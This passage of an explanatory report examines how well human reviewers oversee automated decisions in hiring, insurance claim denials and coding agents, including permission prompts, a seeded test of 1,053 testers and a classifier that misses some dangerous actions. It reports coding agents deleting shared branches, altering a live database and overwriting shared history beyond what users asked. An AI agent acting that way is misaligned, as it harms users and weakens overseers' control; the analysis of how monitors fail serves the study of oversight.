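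They also expect the duty to be difficult to enforce. Proving that a reviewer relied too much on an output usually requires knowing what the right decision would have been, and in many cases there is no agreed answer. This is especially hard in hiring, because an employer never sees how the people it rejected would have done the job. A regulator could more easily prove that a manager never opened the applications.

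Neither article applies to hiring yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review reports that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July, postponed the rules for high-risk systems in employment to 2 December 2027. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain both articles. Until December 2027, the GDPR remains the main EU-wide rule on how far a person must be involved in rejecting an applicant.

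### An experiment with 1,411 professionals

All these rules assume that a person who considers a recommendation properly will improve on it. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested part of this assumption with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes the design.

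The researchers first asked 528 members of the public to act as applicants. Each applicant added up as many sets of four numbers as possible in five minutes and decided how much of a loan to repay. The researchers then trained software to predict who would do well. A "generic" version used each applicant's gender, nationality, age, education, income and an interview score. It favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. A "fair" version left out gender and nationality.

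Each professional then made twelve choices, each between two applicants. Some had no AI, some had the fair version, and some had the generic version. Human resources staff earned more if the person they hired had done more sums, and bankers earned more if their borrower had repaid more. Those with the generic version learned beforehand that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the two versions equally often. Even when the software favoured one applicant as strongly as possible, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), the fuller report, shows what they lost as a result.

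| Group | Average result of the applicants they chose | Average result of the applicants the AI recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, no AI | 59.1 sums | – |
| Hiring, fair AI | 59.9 sums | 61.2 sums |
| Hiring, generic AI | 59.9 sums | 64.8 sums |
| Lending, no AI | 109.1 repaid on a loan of 100 | – |
| Lending, fair AI | 107.2 repaid | 114.9 repaid |
| Lending, generic AI | 109.8 repaid | 119.8 repaid |

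Professionals without AI did no better than random choice, and having AI didn't improve their choices. The last column probably overstates the software's performance, because the researchers had trained it on the same applicants. But the professionals could hardly have known that, and most would have earned more by following the software.

The overrides did not remove the software's bias either. On their own, the professionals tended to favour women and Germans. The fair version removed the preference for women, and the generic version made people less likely to choose Italians. The 2024 paper reports that the generic version also turned the preference for women into discrimination against them, but the detailed results in the 2025 report show a weaker preference for women overall and a reversal among male professionals.

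Professionals who rejected about 45% of the strongest recommendations still let discrimination through. They were no more likely to reject advice from the discriminatory system than from the fair one, and some of their overrides reflected their own preferences about whom to hire.

### Whose interests the reviewer serves

Gaudeul and colleagues later interviewed 13 of the participants and held small workshops with them. They report that these participants saw it as their job to represent their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. When the company's interests conflicted with their own view of fairness, the participants put the company first. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and complained that they rarely learned whether their decisions had been right.

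Thirteen volunteers can't show how common this attitude is. The experiment also gives little evidence of it, because participants didn't follow the discriminatory version more often, even though it would have earned them more. But the attitude is plausible, and it is a problem for any law that relies on hiring managers to protect applicants. The employer pays the manager, sets the targets and decides on promotion, while most applicants never meet the manager. A manager who believes the company wants a certain kind of employee may read a biased score carefully and approve it. That would be deliberate non-action, so the manager would be meaningfully involved under Article 22A, and the applicant would have to rely on discrimination law instead.

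Other experiments have had mixed results on whether reviewers correct bias. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports a University of Washington study in which 528 Americans screened applicants for 16 kinds of job with simulated AI advice, and mirrored the AI's racial bias even when it was moderate. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), recruiters improved on the AI's gender fairness. AI recommendations alone scored at most 0.699 on a measure where higher is fairer, and the candidates whom recruiters picked from those recommendations scored 0.791. Recruiters who reviewed the recommendations and then searched for more candidates themselves produced the fairest groups. The manager in the ICO's example could do the equivalent by opening some of the red applications.

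### Whether explanations help

If reviewers override the wrong results, an obvious remedy is to show them why the software reached its result. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, everyone who had AI support also saw an explanation. Plus or minus signs next to each characteristic, calculated with a standard technique called LIME, showed how that characteristic had affected the grade. A professional using the generic version could see, for example, two plus signs beside "male" and two minus signs beside "female".

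It would be hard to make discrimination more visible than these explanations did, yet participants still didn't reject the generic version more often than the fair one. This shows that an explanation isn't enough. Explanations may still have helped, because no group received the recommendations without them, and participants might have done even worse in that case.

Benk and Miller's word-puzzle experiment, described earlier, did compare recommendations with and without explanations. Those with explanations lowered people's threshold more, without significantly improving their discrimination. If the same happens in hiring, explanations will make managers more ready to act on the software's suggestions without helping them disagree at the right times. A word-puzzle experiment is weak evidence about hiring, but together with the larger experiment it gives employers little reason to count explanations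 as a safeguard.

One likely reason is that an explanation describes how the software reached a score, but the manager needs to know whether the applicant could do the job. A manager can't check "Low score for adaptability" without reading the applicant's answers, which is the step the manager skipped. "No forklift licence" is much more useful because a manager can compare it with the CV in seconds.

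The applicant can check such a claim even faster and has more reason to do so. Under the ICO's draft guidance, as Slaughter and May describe it, people must receive enough information about an automated decision to understand which aspects of their case influenced it. Employers may therefore catch more errors by sending an explanation to the rejected applicant than by showing it to the manager.

### Why no law sets a minimum override rate

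The UK GDPR, the EU's GDPR and the AI Act set no minimum override rate, and the ICO's advice to auditors doesn't suggest one. A regulator might be tempted to set one, because an override rate is easier to check than whether human involvement was "meaningful".

A target for changing recommendations would reward changes whether or not they were improvements. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations and 20 are wrong. A manager with a 5% target must change 50, so at least 30 changes will replace a sound recommendation with a worse one. In hiring, this means turning away suitable people or interviewing unsuitable ones to satisfy an auditor. The ICO recognises that reviewers can do damage, since it recommends a process for overturning the decisions of a "rogue" reviewer.

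A target would also miss the problem the ICO found. The manager in the invented example, whose overall rate is 8%, would easily meet a target without opening any red applications. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment would have met almost any target.

A low rate is still a good reason to ask questions, if the employer calculates it separately for each score band and manager. Suppose the blind check described above finds that five of 100 red applicants deserved an interview. Even allowing for chance, this means at least ten or so of the 600 did, and the manager rejected them all. The employer should then find out whether the manager opened the applications, how much time the workload allowed, and whether anyone had discouraged overrides.

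A manager's override rate is informative only if it covers enough applicants. A careful manager who overrides one red score in twenty on average still has a 13% chance of overriding none out of 40. Changes in the rate over time also need careful interpretation, because people may put in less effort as an AI becomes more accurate, as Dell'Acqua argues in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. If overrides become rarer after an employer installs a better tool, managers may have fewer errors to correct, or they may have stopped looking for them. Records of which applications they opened, and for how long, would help distinguish between these explanations.

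## Insurance doctors who signed algorithmic denials in batches

The time reviewers spend on each case is central to a dispute over Cigna, an American company that insures or administers health plans for about 18 million people. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023), in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, reported that Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software picked out the claims, and the doctors signed the denials in batches.

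### How PxDx works

Cigna calls the process PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". After treating a patient, a doctor sends Cigna a bill with one code for the procedure and another for the diagnosis. Software checks whether that diagnosis is on Cigna's list of accepted reasons for the procedure. If it is, Cigna pays automatically; otherwise, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna, who signs a letter refusing payment because the procedure was "not medically necessary".

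An ordinary denial passes through a nurse and a medical director and can cost a few hundred dollars to process, former executives told the news organisation ProPublica. Cigna had therefore spent less by paying every claim for cheap tests, but signing denials in batches made it worthwhile to refuse them. Cigna added a test for nerve damage to the list after estimating in 2014 that it would then refuse more than 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying. It expected to save about $2.4 million, or $135 for each refused claim.

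Under the cost rule, an insurer has little reason to spend $300 on checking a $300 claim. It can avoid the check by paying all such claims, in which case the insurer or the employer funding the plan pays for some useless tests. It can also avoid the check by refusing every claim whose code isn't on the list, but then some patients may have to pay for tests they needed.

### What 1.2 seconds can prove

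ProPublica's follow-up article in May 2023 attributes the 1.2-second average to internal spreadsheets that tracked how fast the doctors worked. Neither article gives the calculation, so it isn't clear whether the time includes any reading or only the signing. A former Cigna doctor described signing 50 claims in ten seconds, which is faster than the average. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (Danas and Tishyevich, 2025), a court filing by both sides, Cigna's lawyers call the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but don't offer another.

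The number of denials is better evidence because it doesn't depend on anyone timing the reviews. According to the spreadsheet, one medical director denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. Two months contain about 320 working hours, so a doctor who did nothing else would have had less than ten seconds per claim, which is too little time for anyone to open a patient's records, read them and compare them with a coverage policy.

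An average of 1.2 seconds per claim doesn't prove that the doctors gave the denials no thought. Suppose 200 claims are for the same test with the same diagnosis code. A doctor who spends four minutes confirming that the policy excludes this combination, then signs all 200 without considering any of the patients, also averages 1.2 seconds.

A long review time is weak evidence of a good review. ProPublica describes Nick van Terheyden, a physician whose doctor ordered a $350 vitamin D test because he had bone pain. The test found a deficiency, but Cigna refused to pay. When he appealed, another Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. That review must have taken more than a second if somebody looked at his records, but its reasoning was circular, since van Terheyden could hardly have documented a deficiency without a test. An outside reviewer later found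 the test necessary, and Cigna paid.

As with the hiring manager's unread applications, an auditor can use review time to rule out that a doctor reviewed each case individually, but not to confirm that a review was careful.

### Cigna's defence

Cigna (2023) responded that the media had misrepresented a process for paying doctors faster. On its website, Cigna makes these points:

- It reviews the claims after treatment, so a denial never stops a patient from getting care.
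- PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. For vitamin D tests, the list contains more than 200 accepted diagnosis codes.
- The software automatically approves 94% of the claims it checks, and PxDx denials are less than 1% of all Cigna's claims.
- The treating doctor can resubmit a refused claim with an updated code and receive payment automatically, or appeal.
- Most patients pay nothing extra, because doctors in Cigna's network shouldn't bill them for a refused service.
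- The software only matches codes and uses no algorithms or AI.
- Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, has a similar process. Cigna adds a review by medical directors, who are available to discuss the claim with the treating doctor.
- Savings go to employers and other clients, and medical directors have no incentive to refuse claims.

In the joint filing, Cigna adds that medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before agreeing to a denial.

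If these points are accurate, the typical error did limited damage, since refusing to pay for a vitamin D test is much less serious than missing a brain bleed. But the 94% figure describes what the software approved without a doctor, so it doesn't measure the doctors' work. A useful measure would be the share of mismatched claims that medical directors decided to pay, but Cigna does not appear to have published it.

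The comparison with Medicare is also incomplete, because ProPublica reports that Medicare's automatic system blocks wrongly coded claims but doesn't reject payment on medical grounds. A letter asking for a different code describes a clerical problem, whereas a doctor's signature under "not medically necessary" implies a medical judgement. Cigna (2025) also rejects the word "algorithm" in its formal answer to a lawsuit. A fixed procedure for matching codes is an algorithm in the ordinary sense, though not AI, and the doctors' task would be the same whatever the procedure was called.

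### When signing in batches is reasonable

Approving denials in batches makes sense when the billing codes contain everything a reviewer needs. If a clinic accidentally bills twice for one blood test, a doctor doesn't need to read the patient's history to reject the second charge. A vitamin D test is harder to judge from codes, because the treating doctor may have ordered it for a good reason that the codes don't show. Two former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that the claims sent to them for denial lacked even the patient's race and sex.

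An insurer can also justify signing denials in batches by having doctors check its rule against a random sample of patients' files. At five minutes each, reading 300,000 files would take 25,000 hours, or two months' work for about 78 doctors, while reading 300 would take 25 hours. If none of the 300 denials was wrong, the insurer could be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of the rest were. If 30 were wrong, it could estimate that roughly 30,000 patients had lost money they were owed. The insurer should sample each procedure separately, because a low error rate for chemical peels could keep the overall rate low even if many denials of nerve tests were wrong.

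Errors also need to be easy to correct, and somebody has to correct them. Patients depend on their doctors to resubmit claims with better codes, and Cigna itself estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. Even Van Terheyden, who had medical training and was unusually persistent, didn't get the outside reviewer's decision until seven months after the test.

Cigna bears most of the responsibility for the unread denials. It designed the process and sent medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases. A former executive who helped conceive the system said his team thought it might be in a legal grey zone, and that the legal department approved it. The doctors could still have asked for a sample of files, or refused to sign letters that implied a judgement they hadn't made.

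### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

PxDx is easy to confuse with nH Predict, a tool built by naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, because patients sued over both in 2023. The commonly quoted "90% error rate" comes from the nH Predict lawsuit and does not concern Cigna.

| | Cigna's PxDx | UnitedHealth's nH Predict |
|---|---|---|
| What the software does | Matches a procedure code with accepted diagnoses | Predicts how many days of care a patient will need |
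| When the insurer uses it | After treatment | While the patient is receiving care |
| What a denial usually affects | A bill of a few hundred dollars | Further care in a nursing or rehabilitation facility |
| The main allegation about staff | Doctors signed without reviewing the patient | Staff had to keep close to the prediction |

Potter's critical account of the case, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (2026), describes the allegations about nH Predict. The tool compares each patient with a database of about six million others. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who had broken his leg and ankle, received about 19 days of covered rehabilitation before UnitedHealth stopped paying. His family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. UnitedHealth has denied that nH Predict makes coverage decisions.

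Potter reports that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted length, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. If the target applied to each patient, a 20-day stay could vary by only about five hours, which left staff almost no room for judgement. If it applied to the average, they could extend one patient's stay by shortening another's. Either way, a reviewer could study a case for an hour, conclude that the prediction was wrong and still have a strong reason to follow it, and review times would not show this.

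### Why the reversal rate isn't the error rate

The 90% figure is the share of appealed denials that UnitedHealth allegedly reversed. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Rogin, reporting for PBS News, gives the same appeal rate for more than 49 million denials by insurers in 2021, so it may not be specific to nH Predict. If both percentages are right, patients appealed about two of every 1,000 denials and won about 1.8, which shows almost nothing about the other 998.

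Patients who appeal differ from those who don't. They may have clearer evidence, larger bills, or relatives with time to make phone calls. Suppose an insurer refuses 1,000 claims, 200 of them wrongly. If 20 of the wrongly refused patients and five of the other 800 appeal, and every appeal is decided correctly, 80% of appeals succeed even though only 20% of the refusals were wrong.

The table shows the range of error rates compatible with published or alleged figures, if every appeal reached the right answer.

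| Denials | Share appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded | Possible share of all denials that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| nH Predict, as alleged | 0.2% | 90% | 0.2% to nearly 100% |
| All Medicare Advantage plans, 2023 | 12% | 80% | 10% to 98% |
| Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans | 20% | 80% | 16% to 96% |

Medicare Advantage is the private alternative to traditional Medicare. The second row comes from Potter. The third comes from a congressional committee chair's letter, which ProPublica reported in May 2023. That row covers requests for approval before treatment, not PxDx, though the letter suggested that PxDx might have similar rates.

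Even the lower limits are uncertain, because a reversal doesn't always mean the first reviewer made a mistake. The patient may have sent new records, or the insurer may have decided that a small claim wasn't worth contesting. Upheld denials can also be wrong, as van Terheyden's first appeal shows.

A high reversal rate is a serious warning to the insurer. Potter reports that plans overturned 97% of appealed denials in nursing-facility cases that naviHealth had processed. An insurer that overturns almost all its appealed denials has good reason to check a random sample of the ones nobody appealed.

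### The court rulings up to late 2026

In the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025), Judge Dale Drozd let part of the PxDx case continue. The patients' plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was necessary. Cigna argued that it kept this promise because its doctors used the software. Drozd held that the plain language of the plans doesn't allow an algorithm to make that decision, even if a medical director "pushes the button". British regulators take much the same view of a hiring manager who clicks through an algorithm's output without considering it.

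Drozd had to assume for this ruling that the patients' allegations were true. The *Third Amended Complaint* (Danas, Clarkson and colleagues, 2024) took the 1.2-second figure from ProPublica, so the ruling doesn't confirm it. Drozd dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits because the patients hadn't identified plan terms that covered their treatment. He also found that three of the six plaintiffs had not gone through PxDx. One of them was Suzanne Kisting-Leung, after whom the case is named, so her refused ultrasound is a poor example of the process.

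By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages in the case (Morbey and Nicholson, 2026, *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines*). On 30 October the plaintiffs asked to represent a class of three million people (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*). The proposed timetable would give Cigna until January 2027 to respond. A similar suit is under way in Connecticut.

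In the UnitedHealth case, Judge John Tunheim ruled in February 2025 that patients could sue for breach of contract over the company's promises about how it would make coverage decisions. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to disclose how nH Predict was built and whether the company had meant it to replace doctors, according to Potter. By September that case was also moving towards a decision on whether to certify a class.

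The surviving claims depend mainly on who was supposed to make the decision, whereas a malpractice case depends on the medical standard of care. An insurer could therefore lose even if most of its denials were correct. Neither ruling decided whether the software was accurate or the denials were medically wrong.

### Laws that require a clinician's decision

California's Health and Safety Code allows only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues, to deny care as medically unnecessary. Cigna argued that its doctors satisfied this rule by approving or denying the claims. Drozd disagreed because, on the alleged facts, the algorithm made the denials and doctors couldn't oversee it in 1.2 seconds. He also held that the federal law on employee benefits doesn't override the California rule, because the rule regulates insurance. But state insurance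 law generally doesn't apply to employers that pay their workers' claims themselves, so many Americans lack this protection.

A newer California law, SB 1120, took effect in January 2025 and bars AI tools from refusing, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. The clinician who decides must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. A federal rule that took effect in January 2024 similarly requires Medicare Advantage insurers to base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient, so a predicted length of stay can't be the only reason to end care.

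A law that lists what the clinician must consider is easier to enforce than one that only says who must decide. Cigna could point to a doctor's signature on every denial. But under SB 1120, a log showing that the doctor never opened the patient's history would be evidence of a violation, even if the claim had stayed on the screen for a long time.

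## Developers who approve almost every action of a coding agent

Programmers who use AI coding agents also approve long runs of requests in seconds, though they see the requests one at a time. Unlike Cigna's doctors, they have been tested on whether they notice a bad request. When Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, hired 1,053 testers and showed each of them one dangerous command among ordinary ones, only 143 blocked it.

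### How permission prompts work

A coding agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out programming tasks by itself. If a user asks it to fix a faulty login page, the agent reads the relevant files, edits the code, runs commands to test the result and continues until the page works. The commands usually run on the user's computer with the user's access, so a bad one can delete files or publish passwords. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) lists some incidents inside the company. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared code repository. Another tried to change the structure of a live database.

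The traditional safeguard is the permission prompt. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code in Manual mode asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. The user can allow the action, refuse it, or choose not to be asked again about actions of that kind. After a refusal, the agent usually looks for another way to do the task. Users can also turn off all prompts.

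Unlike a drug alert or a sepsis alert, a permission prompt appears for every action of a certain type, whether or not the software has detected anything wrong. Most prompts are for harmless commands, such as running a project's tests, so a careful user will approve nearly all of them.

### What a 97% approval rate shows

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic doesn't explain the change. Users may have become less attentive, or the agent may have proposed fewer bad commands as the models improved.

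Anthropic argues that a rate this high suggests many users approve commands by reflex. The rate alone is weak evidence of that, since a user who refused every dangerous command and no others would approve 99.9% of commands if one in 1,000 were dangerous. Real users refuse far more than one in 1,000, probably because they also refuse commands that are merely useless or mistaken.

Anthropic's other evidence is that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval before it starts work. Users are therefore willing to say no to the agent, so general passivity can't explain the 97% approval rate. But a plan describes a whole task in ordinary language, and users see it while they are thinking about what they want. Rejecting a plan is also a normal way to ask for changes, such as a different design, while few people have a preference about which command lists the files in a folder.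 Users would therefore reject plans far more often than individual actions even if they read every prompt carefully.

The 97% also covers only the prompts that still appear. By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point turned off the prompts, either entirely or for a kind of command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off. Nearly half of those who used Claude Code in a terminal had written rules that approved certain commands automatically. Many of these rules permit almost anything, because they let the agent run any program in a language such as Python, including one it has written that deletes everything.

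The cost rule can settle whether a developer should read each prompt. As an invented example, suppose a developer gets 200 prompts a day, needs ten seconds to read each one, and one prompt in 10,000 is for a dangerous command. Reading them all takes 33 minutes a day, and a dangerous command appears about every 50 working days, so even a developer who never misses one spends about 28 hours reading for each one caught. That time is well spent if the command could destroy customers' records, but wasted on a practice project with a backup, where the worst result is an hour's lost work.

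### The test with 1,053 people

Anthropic hired the testers through a research company, and they worked in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. The command did not run even if the tester approved it. Anthropic gave the same commands to its classifier, a second AI model that can block an agent's actions in place of the user.

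| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands (95% confidence interval about 12% to 16%), and the classifier caught 89%. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that the classifier still let 11% through.

The testers would have been little help as a second check on the classifier. They blocked 15% of the commands that it caught but only 5% of those it missed. Adding their refusals to the classifier's would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943. In hospitals, by contrast, pharmacists and nurses seem to have caught many of the bad orders that doctors had let through.

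Testers also blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands as sessions went on, about 17% of those that came early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. This looks like the alert fatigue described in hospitals. But the drop might partly reflect differences between people, because testers who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner and may never have read any of the prompts.

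Fatigue during the session explains few of the misses. If all testers had blocked the command at the early rate of 17%, about 179 would have blocked it instead of 143, and the other 870 or so would still have approved it. They may already have been in the habit of clicking "yes" after months of using such tools, may not have understood the command, or may not have cared what happened to the test environment.

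### Whether the test shows that developers are inattentive

That last possibility is the main weakness of the test. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had nothing to lose if the agent deleted it. In the survey reported in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 82.2% of the software practitioners who answered questions about permissions said they were more likely to approve a request in a controlled or isolated environment. Some testers may have made the same judgement. A developer working on the only copy of a client's database would probably check requests more carefully, but nobody has published a seeded test of developers on their own projects.

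Anthropic also had a commercial reason to want this result. It published the test when it announced that the classifier would replace permission prompts by default for many customers, and it reported in the same announcement that business customers who use the classifier submit about 25% more code changes. Slightly favourable framing could not explain a gap of 800 to 6, but an independent team should repeat the test, preferably with commands that Anthropic did not choose.

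The article also gives no false alarm rate for the testers, so we cannot calculate how well they told dangerous commands from harmless ones (their d′). As an illustration, the table combines their 13.6% hit rate with three possible false alarm rates.

| Harmless commands refused (assumed) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 3% | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| 10% | 0.2 | 1.2 |

The 3% refusal rate in the middle row comes from ordinary use of Claude Code. It implies a d′ of about 0.8, which is poor, and a strong reluctance to refuse. But those users were different people doing different work, and some of their refusals were presumably correct.

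The same gap makes the decline during a session hard to interpret. If testers kept refusing 3% of harmless commands throughout, their d′ fell from about 0.9 to 0.2, which means they almost lost the ability to spot danger. If their refusals of harmless commands also fell, from 3% to 0.5%, their d′ did not change and they only became more reluctant to refuse anything. Breaks or shorter sessions might restore lost ability, but a prompt that makes refusing easier would help more if the problem is reluctance.

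People can do much better than the testers when the task is easier. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 34 people from outside the software industry approved or denied each of 18 actions by a simulated assistant that handled email, travel and shopping. Eleven actions were necessary for the assigned tasks, and the other seven went beyond them, such as reading the user's bank transactions. On average, participants blocked 59.6% of the excessive actions and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.8.

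Yan's participants had only 18 prompts to read, all in plain language, and more than a third of the actions deserved a refusal. A developer gets far more prompts, written as commands, and hardly any of the actions are dangerous. The comparison suggests that the testers' poor score was due in good part to the design of the prompts and the rarity of danger, rather than to a fixed limit on what people can notice.

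### Replacing the user with a classifier

Anthropic's auto mode replaces permission prompts in Claude Code. It allows some actions without any check, such as reading files and editing code inside the project, because these are harmless or easy to undo. A classifier checks most other actions before they run. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to approve an action. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

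The classifier has two stages. A fast filter errs on the side of blocking, and a slower check then re-evaluates whatever the filter blocked. In March, Anthropic published results for each stage on two sets of real actions from its employees' work.

| | Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 | Dangerous actions missed, out of 52 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

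Adding the second stage cuts false alarms by about 95% but also lets through more of the dangerous actions. Anthropic accepted this tradeoff because a tool that blocks one harmless action in twelve would be very annoying, and annoyed users turn their safeguards off.

The 17% miss rate is about nine of 52 cases, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8% to 30%. It is higher than the 11% in the test with 1,053 people, although Anthropic had strengthened the classifier between the two tests. The 52 cases are the more realistic test because they came from agents that went too far while trying to help. Anthropic found them in sessions where an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later, so people had noticed every one of them.

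In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. One user had asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Users who read the approval prompt have an advantage over any classifier because they know what they meant. The testers had no such advantage in the seeded test, because its commands were dangerous whatever the user had asked for.

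Anthropic conceded in March that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for somebody who carefully checks every action. The testers' results suggest that few users are that careful. For most users, the realistic alternatives are approving prompts without reading them or turning the prompts off, and auto mode's classifier is very likely safer than either.

Anthropic's data from real sessions doesn't show whether serious harm is more common with manual approval or in auto mode. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These percentages don't account for how often sessions in each mode were flagged. If the system flagged one manual session in 1,000 and three auto mode sessions in 1,000, serious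 harm would be slightly more common in auto mode. Users also choose their mode, and may choose differently for risky work.

Auto mode became the default for new sessions on several subscription plans on 14 August 2026. It is now the default on every plan for people who use a recent version in a terminal or popular code editor, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves before high-stakes changes to live systems. A developer who uses auto mode for everyday work and follows that advice has a much better defence than one who approves 200 prompts a day without reading them, even though the second developer's log contains 200 human approvals.

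### Experienced users who approve automatically but interrupt more

Some developers who stop reading prompts may have chosen a different way to oversee the agent. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an analysis, published by Anthropic in February 2026, of millions of interactions with its models. New users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But the experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users.

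Anthropic suggests that new users check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. This would be deliberate delegation. The interpretation is plausible because experienced users interrupt the agent more often, whereas people who had simply stopped paying attention would interrupt it less.

Some of the increase comes from removing the approval prompts, though. A user who is asked to approve each action can stop the agent by refusing, so has little need to interrupt it. Without the prompts, the user can object only by interrupting. The comparison is also between different people, and those who found the agent untrustworthy may have stopped using it long before their 750th session.

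Users' reasons for interrupting have little to do with danger. In 32% of cases they wanted to supply missing technical information or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others had received enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. Interrupting works well when an agent is building the wrong thing, because the user can throw the work away, but it works poorly against a deletion, which may finish before anyone has read the command. The higher interruption rate is therefore decent evidence that experienced users watch the quality of the work, but weak evidence that they would prevent an irreversible mistake.

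### When more prompts make a system less safe

If each request uses up some of a reviewer's attention, asking about everything can be worse than asking about less. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, turns this idea into a simple model. Software gives each of an agent's actions a risk score, lets the low-scoring ones through and sends the rest to a person. The chance that this person catches a dangerous action depends on how many requests they have already reviewed:

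r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

Here r is the reviewer's reliability, n is the number of requests so far, and C is the reviewer's capacity. Reviewers catch every dangerous action until they reach their capacity, and then their reliability falls by two percentage points with each request until it reaches 20%. With a capacity of 25, a reviewer catches everything up to the 25th request, 60% at the 45th, and 20% from the 65th onwards.

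Turan applied the model to 125 agent actions, most of them chosen because they were hard to judge, and varied the share sent to the reviewer.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

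Dangerous actions can run unreviewed if the software sends too few to the reviewer, but a reviewer who is sent too many gets tired and misses dangerous ones. The safest number to send is somewhere in between, and it is higher when the reviewer can handle more.

Cutting approval prompts improves safety only if the software keeps the prompts for dangerous actions. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions, ten of them dangerous and spread evenly through the day, and the reviewer has a capacity of 25. A reviewer who sees all 200 catches about four of the ten. If the software sends only the 40 riskiest actions and these include eight of the dangerous ones, the reviewer catches between seven and eight. If it picks 40 actions at random, they will include only two dangerous ones on average, so the reviewer will catch at most two on average.

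Turan states that the result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, and that the paper simulates reviewers without measuring real ones. The model also leaves out recovery, so breaks don't restore a reviewer's attention, and it treats a glance at a harmless command as using as much attention as a difficult decision.

In the seeded test, testers got worse after many prompts, as they do in the model. But even early on, they caught only 17% of the dangerous commands, compared with 100% in the model. Sending people like these fewer prompts would help far less than the model predicts, unless it also changed how they approached each prompt.

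Yan's experiment suggests that people don't automatically read prompts more carefully when they get fewer of them. One group saw only ten prompts instead of 18, because an AI model handled the rest, and blocked 53.9% of the excessive actions, slightly less than the people who saw all 18. Another group set their own rules in advance and then saw about 11 prompts each. They allowed 67% of the excessive actions that came up for approval, compared with 40% among people who decided on every action. Setting the rules may have made them feel that they had already made the important decisions. Eighteen prompts are probably too few to tire anyone, so these results don't refute the fatigue model.

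### How developers oversee agents in practice

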